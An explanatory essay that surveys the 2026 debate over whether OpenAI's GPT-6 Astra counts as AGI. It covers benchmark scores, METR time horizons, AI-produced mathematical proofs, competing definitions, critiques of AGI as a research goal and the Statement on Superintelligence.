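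News reports differed on whether this was also the company's position. In *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, Franzen (2026) wrote that OpenAI considered Astra the likely start of AGI, and linked the claim to the definition in the company's Charter. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, Horne (2026) wrote that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI, and that Brockman was giving his personal opinion. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) quotes a report that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, now that no contract depended on it, a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term.

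OpenAI's other leaders gave different answers. About a week before the launch, Altman told *TIME* that OpenAI was not quite at AGI but by the end of 2026 would have an internal system that he would call AGI. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said at about the same time that the company was 80 per cent of the way there. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the launch, reports these statements and argues that if AGI had really arrived, the disagreement would have ended. But the disagreement could continue even after AGI arrived, just as biologists still disagree about whether viruses are alive although they know in detail what viruses do.

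A few days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" (Kanchwala, *'AGI Has Arrived'*). He had already said so once in 2026, citing the popularity of AI agents as evidence (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*). Huang had an obvious commercial interest. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, and another 400,000 were on the way (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*).

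The AGI Society, which runs the AGI conferences, responded on September 10. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or what evidence would be enough. Brockman's claim is especially hard to check because an AGI "era" can begin before anyone has built AGI.

### Marcus's ten tasks

Gary Marcus answered Huang by pointing to a list of ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had published in December 2024. They had made a bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027:

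1. Watch a new film, follow the plot and know when to laugh.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions about the characters and their motives.
3. Write short, engaging biographies without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a user who is not an expert.
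7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
9. Make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.
10. Turn any mathematical proof written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus and Brundage regarded success at eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence of generality. But a system that failed all three prize-winning tasks could score at most seven, so passing requires work that almost no human can do. That makes the list a poor test of ordinary human-level ability. It is a better test of AI's overall progress, and Marcus can't change it to keep up with new models.

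Some of the tasks now look achievable. Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games are relevant to the fourth, though those games are much simpler than most commercial ones. Several models have also converted long proofs into a form that a computer can check. But nobody has judged a current system on all ten tasks.

### Creativity and learning

Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra did nothing he could not do himself, although it worked faster. He thought it lacked a creative spark. This is a weak objection to the claim that Astra has human-level intelligence, since Goertzel is an expert and a machine that can do everything he can would already be remarkable. It makes more sense as an objection to the claim that Astra can originate ideas as the best scientists do.

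Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed testing that ability by training a system only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis also expects an AGI to be consistent, so a system that does brilliant work in one setting but is helpless in another would not qualify. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) describes Hassabis's test alongside other meanings of AGI and settles on "Proto-AGI" as the right label for Astra.

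Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to the way models learn. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, but would learn and reason better. Inefficient learning is a serious problem under Chollet's definition, which equates intelligence with learning efficiency. It hardly matters under definitions based on ability, because someone who took thirty years to learn French can speak it as well as someone who learned it faster. Machines can also share what they learn by copying it.

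Models cannot retain what they learn in use, which is a problem under more definitions. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, for example, Astra invented a shorthand for recording each game's rules and planning its moves, but Huxiu points out that it did not keep the shorthand afterwards and could not build on it in other tasks. A human player who developed such a system would probably still remember it the next day.

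### Astra's scores

Astra does best on problems with definite answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model has "saturated" Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a set of problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI, meaning that the test is now too easy to show further progress. Astra scores lower on tasks that involve using a computer.

| Test | What the system must do | Astra's score |
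|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Complete tasks by operating ordinary software | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete difficult tasks as an agent | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks through a computer's command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer very hard academic questions | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Carry out automated workflows | 41.4% |

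These percentages do not measure how Astra compares with people. Most people would score close to zero on FrontierMath, so 97.6 per cent is far above the human level. Yet some of the tasks that Astra fails might be routine for an office worker. Astra is also improving quickly where it is weaker. On OSWorld 2.0, it took about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, compared with about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7 per cent.

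Some of the evidence in Astra's favour can't be expressed as a score. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who had early access, said Astra could work on a complex project for several days. One result was a website that lets visitors walk through the Library of Alexandria and read its scrolls. Huxiu also describes a demonstration in which OpenAI asked two models to build a job-search site for someone changing careers. The older model worked for more than 13 minutes without asking a question and delivered a finished site. Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to move into. Morris and colleagues include knowing when to ask for help among the abilities an AGI needs, so Astra's question was a better sign of AGI than the older model's finished site. But nearly all these examples came from OpenAI or people it had given early access.

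AI models have done less well in independent tests of real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation where she works. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra ranked highest in Epoch's index of benchmark results, but none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Epoch is one small organisation, and its research may be harder to automate than much other office work.

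An AI agent running a shop in San Francisco did worse. According to Huxiu, it fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without accounting for the consequences, and lost $62,000 in four months. One failure proves little, since people also run shops badly, but an experienced manager would be unlikely to make these mistakes.

### How long a task can AI do?

METR's time horizons are a more systematic measure of the gap between solving difficult problems and working dependably. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and runs an AI agent six times on each. It then fits a curve to the results to estimate the length of task at which the agent would succeed 50 or 80 per cent of the time.

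The two estimates can differ widely. In February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14 and a half hours at 50 per cent but only about an hour at 80 per cent. METR corrected an error in its calculations the next month, but the gap remained large. By May, it was warning that its tasks could no longer reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

Even an 80 per cent success rate is low for many jobs. If an agent has an 80 per cent chance of getting each step right and never notices its mistakes, it has about an 11 per cent chance of completing a ten-step project correctly. An agent that checks its work would do better, which is one reason good judgement matters so much in long projects.

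METR also warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a professional's daily work. It compares AI with skilled people who are new to a project, on mostly technical tasks that a computer can score. Most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that nobody has written down.

The exact figures are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the horizons could be 2.3 times too high or too low if METR's estimates of how long tasks take people were off by as much as people's times typically differ. An estimate of 14.5 hours could then mean anything from about 6 to 33 hours. The time it takes for horizons to double was much more robust, changing by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

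*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to show that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Raising an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

In November, METR published new results on longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models lagged on tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were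 also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The way developers train models probably explains much of this difference. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and developers reward the ones that work. A computer can check a proof or run a program immediately, but it may take years to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports a similar gap inside the companies, comparing horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on their own research work. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated figures were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. This shows how misleading the chart can be as a guide to ordinary work, which is the use METR warns against. It doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because the companies' tasks were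 different.

### Which systems proved the theorems?

Mathematics provides some of the strongest evidence that AI can now do original work, but several different systems were responsible. Fried reports that Astra helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI announced a much bigger result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced that proof. Astra then put the proof into a form that a computer could check.

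In October, an unreleased OpenAI model produced 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026). The same month, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened.

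In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song found a faster guaranteed method for working out the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They credited the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra, a model available to the public, and described their own part as checking, simplifying and explaining the proof.

These results weaken Goertzel's objection about creativity. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture, said the proof of it by OpenAI's AI contains a completely new construction. The conjecture is a claim about which problems are too hard to solve even approximately. However, people chose the questions the systems worked on, and mathematics is unusual in having answers that a computer can check.

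It also matters whether a single system has all the required abilities. If one model proves theorems, another writes the best software and a third runs an office, together they might do what an AGI should do without any of them being an AGI. Even among released models, none led in every area. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 on Epoch's overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but Fable led on software, 167 to 164.

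### Applying the definitions

In early 2026, Todd applied four prominent definitions of AGI and concluded that none had been met. Some of his examples, such as weakness at web navigation, are now out of date because he wrote before Astra. The table below applies the main definitions to the best systems of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. "Untested" means that nobody has published the measurements needed for a verdict.

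| Definition or standard | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's forecast for the imitation game | Met | Interrogators identified GPT-4.5 correctly less than 70% of the time in 2025, even without a persona |
| A wide range of tasks (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Met | Language models have been able to attempt almost any task in words since 2023 |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Untested | Models beat the median skilled adult at many mental tasks, but nobody has agreed on the full set or measured them all |
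| The ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not met | AGI requires full marks in everything, and models still do not retain what they learn in use |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Untested | Nobody can compute the score, and the definition sets no threshold for AGI |
| Any human skill, learned as efficiently as a person learns it (ARC Prize) | Untested | Astra learns small games efficiently, but the games cover few human skills |
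| OpenAI's Charter | Not met | AI agents are unreliable at much office work and cannot do most physical work |
| LEAP's AGI | Not met | The standard covers every mainly non-physical occupation, and the best models fell short at Epoch |
| High-level machine intelligence, later surveys | Not met | Machines cannot do every task better and more cheaply than people |
| Eight of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Untested | Nobody has judged all ten |
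| Transformative AI (Karnofsky) | Not met | AI has not yet changed society as much as the industrial revolution did |
| Strong AI (Searle) | Untested | Scientists have no agreed test for whether a machine understands |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | Not met | Models greatly exceed people in some areas, but not in virtually all of them |

Two of these verdicts are debatable. Someone who excludes physical work from the Charter's definition could say that Astra hasn't been tested against it, especially since OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%*, 2026). Someone who counts an agent's notes as memory could give Astra some points for memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, though it would still need full marks to meet their definition.

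The "Competent AGI" verdict is the most likely to change soon, because a thorough test might well show that current models already match the median skilled adult at most mental tasks. The verdict would then depend on whether learning within a conversation is enough.

### Has the bar moved?

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse the other side of changing the standard whenever a machine meets it. Pamela McCorduck described this habit in her 1979 history of the field, *Machines Who Think*, and it later became known as the AI effect. Once a program can do something, people understand how it works and stop seeing the task as a sign of intelligence. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summarized the effect as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Musser sees the same pattern in how the field responded to chess programs, Go programs and chatbots.

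But there can be good reasons to drop a test, such as learning that a program can pass it without having the other abilities it was meant to indicate. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that programs able to beat anyone at chess would be "programs of general intelligence", and would not be exclusively chess players. This was a reasonable guess when the only good chess players were people. Deep Blue showed that it was wrong in 1997, when it beat the world champion but could do nothing except play chess.

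The Turing test has also partly lost its value as evidence of other abilities. People who can converse fluently can usually also remember yesterday and carry out a plan over several weeks. GPT-4.5 could converse like a person without having those abilities, so passing the test no longer shows that a system has them. Turing might not have accepted this argument, since he proposed the test to replace the question of whether machines think, not to measure their other skills. Those who do accept it should still acknowledge that GPT-4.5's abilities would have astonished earlier generations.

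Some old standards are unchanged and still unmet. In 1965, Simon forecast machines that could do any work a man can do. The machine described in a disputed *Life* quotation attributed to Minsky would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Other standards have become easier for AI to meet. Brockman said in 2019 that an AGI would master more fields than any one person, each at a world-class level, but in 2026 he applied the term to a model without saying that it met that standard.

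Todd gives a practical reason for keeping the definition of AGI demanding. People expect AGI to change the world, so if companies say it is already here and life goes on much as before, the public may conclude there was nothing to prepare for. This argument is about the effects of using the word "AGI", and it would not persuade Agüera y Arcas, who thinks generality arrived in a weak form and has been getting stronger.

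New tests can also make the standard for AGI seem to keep rising. ARC Prize plans to focus the next version of its benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, on invention, which its co-founder Mike Knoop considers the main ability still missing. This is consistent with its earlier position, since it said before anyone passed ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. But if researchers always build the next test around what current models cannot do, models will start with low scores each time, however capable they have become. Marcus and Brundage's bet avoids this problem because its tasks and deadline are fixed.

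## Is AGI a sound concept and a good goal for research?

Some researchers have concluded from these disagreements that their field should stop using the term "AGI", or stop trying to build it. These proposals are separate, because AGI could be a good goal even if the concept is confused, and a precise definition would not make it a good goal. Health is hard to define but well worth pursuing, while a plan for a deadlier nerve gas could be clear and still be terrible.

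### Are people general?

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, object to the word "general" because, they argue, humans are specialists. Evolution made people good at what survival required, such as walking and seeing. These abilities feel easy, but engineers find them harder to automate than chess, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. They argue that even Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only compared with other people, since he loses to programs that are not especially hard to write.

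Demis Hassabis replied in December 2025 that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every computable environment. He thinks a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

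Goldfeder and colleagues are right about the limits, but "general" rarely means "unlimited". A doctor can be a general practitioner without treating every illness. They expect this reply, and say that wording matters when it names the goal of a whole field, because researchers who think of people as general may aim only to copy human abilities and overlook useful ones that people lack. That is a fair warning about definitions based on the human mind, but it is a reason to add tasks to those definitions and does not make the concept incoherent.

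Goldfeder and colleagues propose an alternative, superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), which can learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They say a good definition must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. SAI is hard to assess. If one system learns a new language in a day and a surgical technique in a year, while another takes a month for each, which one adapts faster depends on how much each skill counts. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

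Goldfeder and colleagues also expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, because capacity used for folding laundry is not available for predicting protein structures. AlphaFold, a specialised system, supports this view. But GPT-6.2 Astra, which also writes code and operates office software, supplied the main ideas for a network algorithm that specialists had failed to find for decades. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that a general system might match a specialised one by developing specialised parts. That makes their prediction hard to test, since they could count almost any successful general system as specialised.

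### Is AGI a milestone?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different objection in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, published in May 2025 after some commentators called OpenAI's o3 model AGI. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody could miss a nuclear explosion, and the bomb changed world politics almost immediately. They expect no such moment for AGI, because they think no level of ability would set off sudden effects. A company's announcement that it had built AGI would therefore give businesses and governments no reason to change their plans.

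Their main reason is that a technology affects the economy only as people adopt it, which took decades for electricity and computers. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3 per cent, and it was remarkable for how long it lasted. They also distinguish a system's capability, or what it can do, from its power, or what people allow it to do. An AI system might be able to design a large medical trial, but it cannot run one on patients unless people let it. For the same reason, they think no laboratory test could show that a system outperforms people at most jobs.

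When they wrote, an AGI announcement could still have had consequences, because Microsoft could have lost rights under its contract with OpenAI. Those consequences came from the contract rather than the technology, and the companies have since removed them.

The argument about adoption is weaker in fields where the product is information. Mathematicians can use a proof as soon as they have checked it, and in October 2026 they received hundreds of new AI results in one day. The argument about power assumes that people will choose to restrict AI systems, but someone who wants to do harm has reason not to.

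Narayanan and Kapoor accept that self-improving AI systems could cause sudden changes, and want early warning of this. They point out that AGI and self-improvement could each exist without the other. If they are right, governments should watch for particular abilities instead of waiting for a system that qualifies as AGI.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change, but some people who expect much faster change partly agree with them. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), written jointly with the team behind the scenario *AI 2027*, says that AI is mostly a normal, tool-like technology until "strong AGI" arrives, if it ever does. According to Asterisk, which published the piece, the *AI 2027* team expects progress to accelerate rapidly around the time that AI systems automate AI research.

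### A vague destination

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has answered the complaint that AGI is too vague to aim for. He argues that a vague destination can still give a clear direction from far away, and that people don't start to disagree about where it is until they get close. For example, someone driving from New York to the Rocky Mountains knows to head west, and doesn't have to ask where the mountains begin until they are near Denver.

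This helps to explain why arguments about the definition became so much more common after GPT-4. In 1960 almost any program that could handle a wider range of problems looked like progress, whatever the exact goal. But even then it was not always clear which work would lead towards general intelligence. Chess looked like a step towards a general thinking machine, but work on it led to Deep Blue, which could only play chess. The analogy is also little help to a court or a regulator that may have to decide whether a company has built AGI.

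### Agreeing on the criteria first

Aguilera Briones has proposed that people assess a definition of AGI before using it to argue about whether a system is AGI. They would score the definition as high, partial or low on each of five criteria, following rules written in advance, and give a reason for each score. The work-based definition in OpenAI's Charter scores "partial" on all five.

| Criterion | What the scorer asks | Why the Charter scores "partial" |
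|---|---|---|
| Operationalisability | Could competent testers agree on the result? | It is measurable in principle, but the boundaries of "work" are unclear |
| Generality | Must the system succeed in very different fields, fixed in advance? | It requires breadth, but whoever applies it can choose the occupations |
| Autonomy | Does the definition say whether the system must act on its own? | It mentions autonomy but gives no condition that anyone could check |
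| Comparison | Whom or what must the system beat? | It names human workers, but not their skill or cost |
| Stability | Will the definition mean the same thing in later years? | Jobs change, and no public record would show how OpenAI reinterprets them |

The procedure also involves asking who wrote the definition, who can change the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies it and who can challenge it. OpenAI wrote the Charter and controls any revision. It could gain from an early verdict, which might attract investors, or from a late one, which might delay regulation. The Charter names nobody to certify that a system has met the definition and provides no way to appeal.

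The scores show where the Charter needs more detail before people could use it to settle a dispute. LEAP's definition, which specifies the year, the level of skill and the maximum cost, would probably do better on comparison. The scores cannot show whether AGI should be defined by work at all. Aguilera Briones was the only scorer, and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether others would reach the same results. One reason to doubt that they would is that the version scored in the paper requires work "at or above human level", which is easier to achieve than the Charter's "outperform".

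Aguilera Briones is especially concerned about countries that adopt definitions from abroad. The nineteen countries in one Latin American index produce about 6.6 per cent of the world's output but receive about 1.12 per cent of its AI investment. If their laws refer to AGI, a foreign company may in practice decide when those laws apply. Aguilera Briones thinks each country should be able to examine, challenge and reject a definition, but does not want every country to write its own.

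### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, turn from the concept to the goal. They argue that making AGI the single aim of the field worsens six problems, which they call traps:

- The "illusion of consensus" arises when a shared word hides disagreement. News stories and company announcements often mention AGI as if everyone knew what it meant.
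- "Supercharging bad science" means that vague concepts make weak claims harder to refute. One research team treated a model's ability to link objects with their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination", a word that normally describes a human faculty.
- "Presuming value-neutrality" means treating a choice about values as purely technical. Their examples include Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, in which someone still has to decide which environments matter most.
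- A "goal lottery" occurs when luck or money selects a goal that lacks merit. For decades most researchers neglected neural networks, while companies rushed into expert systems.
- "Generality debt" builds up when developers rely on a tool's flexibility to avoid deciding what it is for. Engineers usually test a product under its normal operating conditions, but a system meant for any environment has none.
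- "Normalised exclusion" leaves affected people and experts from other fields out of the decision. OpenAI and Microsoft, for example, reportedly agreed in private to tie AGI to $100 billion in profits.

The examples show that the problems are real, but not how much the pursuit of AGI contributes to them. Researchers also chase high scores on benchmarks for narrow tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not compare fields that pursue AGI with fields that don't.

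They recommend that researchers set more specific goals, pursue many of them at once and involve more kinds of people in choosing them. One way would be to divide computing power more evenly among approaches. The history of neural networks supports this, because a few researchers kept working on them when they were unfashionable. But neural networks later replaced separate techniques for speech, images and translation, so concentrating on one general approach can also succeed.

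Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider whether researchers could keep AGI as a goal but define it better. They admit that Morris and colleagues avoid some of the traps by separating different meanings of AGI. But they think people usually want AGI to be a single grand vision for the field, which conflicts with having many goals, and that words like "intelligence" will attract hype however carefully researchers define them. If the field must have a single goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. This goal is at least as vague as AGI, and OpenAI already says that its AGI should benefit all of humanity.

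### The ideas behind the pursuit

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres trace much of the motivation for building AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, which sought to "improve" humanity by controlling who had children. "TESCREAL" stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Their ideas range from the hope of using technology to enhance the human body and mind to the view that people should give great weight to the distant future.

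One historical link between transhumanism and eugenics is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres argue that racist, sexist and ableist attitudes remain widespread among people trying to build AGI, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. In their view, companies avoid accountability by talking about "safety" and "benefiting humanity". They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because safety procedures are possible for such systems.

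In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan questions whether the TESCREAL label explains anything. Brennan concedes that it can help outsiders recognise a worldview that many people in Silicon Valley share without noticing it, but says Torres rarely uses it carefully. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes also object that the label lumps together philosophies that contradict one another.

The history of AI supports part of the critique. For example, DeepMind got most of its initial funding from Thiel, who was impatient for the singularity. But Turing and the Dartmouth group wanted machines with human-level intelligence decades before most of these movements existed, so the movements cannot be the origin of the goal. An idea can also be useful despite ugly origins. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which scientists in many fields now use.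 The recommendation to build systems for defined tasks does not depend on this history, because such systems are easier to test whatever their makers believe.

### The case for building it

People who want to build AGI mostly defend the goal by pointing to its possible benefits. Even critics accept that AI could bring some benefits, and a 2025 campaign against superintelligence began its statement by saying that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity". In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggested that powerful AI could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. He thought this might eliminate most cancers, prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases, and double the human lifespan. He also hoped that the economies of developing countries could grow by 20 per cent a year.

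Amodei wanted a general system that could do nearly everything a biologist does: read, form a hypothesis, design an experiment, carry it out and interpret the results. He wanted this because a narrow tool that speeds up one of these steps leaves the others as slow as before. He acknowledged that cells and animals would still grow at their own pace. Narayanan and Kapoor are more sceptical, and argue that a shortage of new findings is not what holds science back.

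Some advocates, including the investor Marc Andreessen in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), also argue that delay would cause preventable deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI could prevent 1 per cent of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 600,000 more deaths. But there are about 8 billion people, so if the same delay reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by 0.01 percentage points, it would save 800,000 lives on average. The argument therefore depends on whether developers would use the extra time to make AI safer, and on how likely a catastrophe is.

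### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, runs the campaign against superintelligence. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on October 22, 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and strong public support for building it. The Statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

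More than 71,000 people have signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. According to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have also signed.

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reproduces the institute's press release, which defines superintelligence as outperforming all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. This is a lower bar than the Statement's, since a system that beat everyone at 60 per cent of tasks would meet the release's definition but not the Statement's. In the release, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, says that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The institute's own poll does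 not quite show this, because it found only that 5 per cent supported the current lack of regulation, and the other 95 per cent could have had many different views. The more relevant result is that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the Statement counterproductive. He argued that only a global body with enormous power could enforce such a ban, and that such a body might be worse than the danger. He also did not see how existing AI research could continue if developers had to establish safety first. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser, called it a "Stop AI" letter. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) calls a ban futile and potentially dangerous.

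In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz explains why he signed anyway and collects other replies. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that people can declare what they want before they have a detailed plan. Tegmark pointed out that campaigners demanded an end to child labour without first defining "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to enforce. He is right. Inspectors can see a child at work in a factory, but a ban on developing superintelligence has to take effect before there is one to inspect. Mowshowitz reads the Statement as forbidding any step with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence. To enforce that, regulators would have to predict what a system could do before its developers had finished training it.

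The conditions for lifting the ban are also open to interpretation. The Statement does not specify how many scientists make a consensus or how to measure public support. That is reasonable for a declaration of principle, but a law would have to define both. In September 2026, after world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their calls on the institute's behalf but said the situation required practical solutions.

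### What a better definition could fix

| Objection | Would a better definition answer it? |
|---|---|
| People are not truly general | Yes, if it lists the tasks and does not claim to cover every possible one |
| People use "AGI" to mean different things | Yes, if they adopt the same definition |
| Nobody can check a claim to have built AGI | Yes, if it comes with a practical test and independent testers |
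| Reaching AGI has no sudden effects | No, because effects also depend on adoption and on what people let AI do |
| A single goal crowds out other research | No, and a clearer goal might attract even more of the money |
| The people affected have no say | Only if they help to write it |
| The ideas behind AGI are discriminatory | No, because the objection is to people's motives and the harm their systems do |
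| Superintelligence could escape human control | No, but a ban would need a clear definition to be enforceable |

A precise definition could make some disputes worse. Ball and Tegmark can both support "safe AI" while the phrase is vague, but they would have to take opposite sides on a law that listed banned systems.
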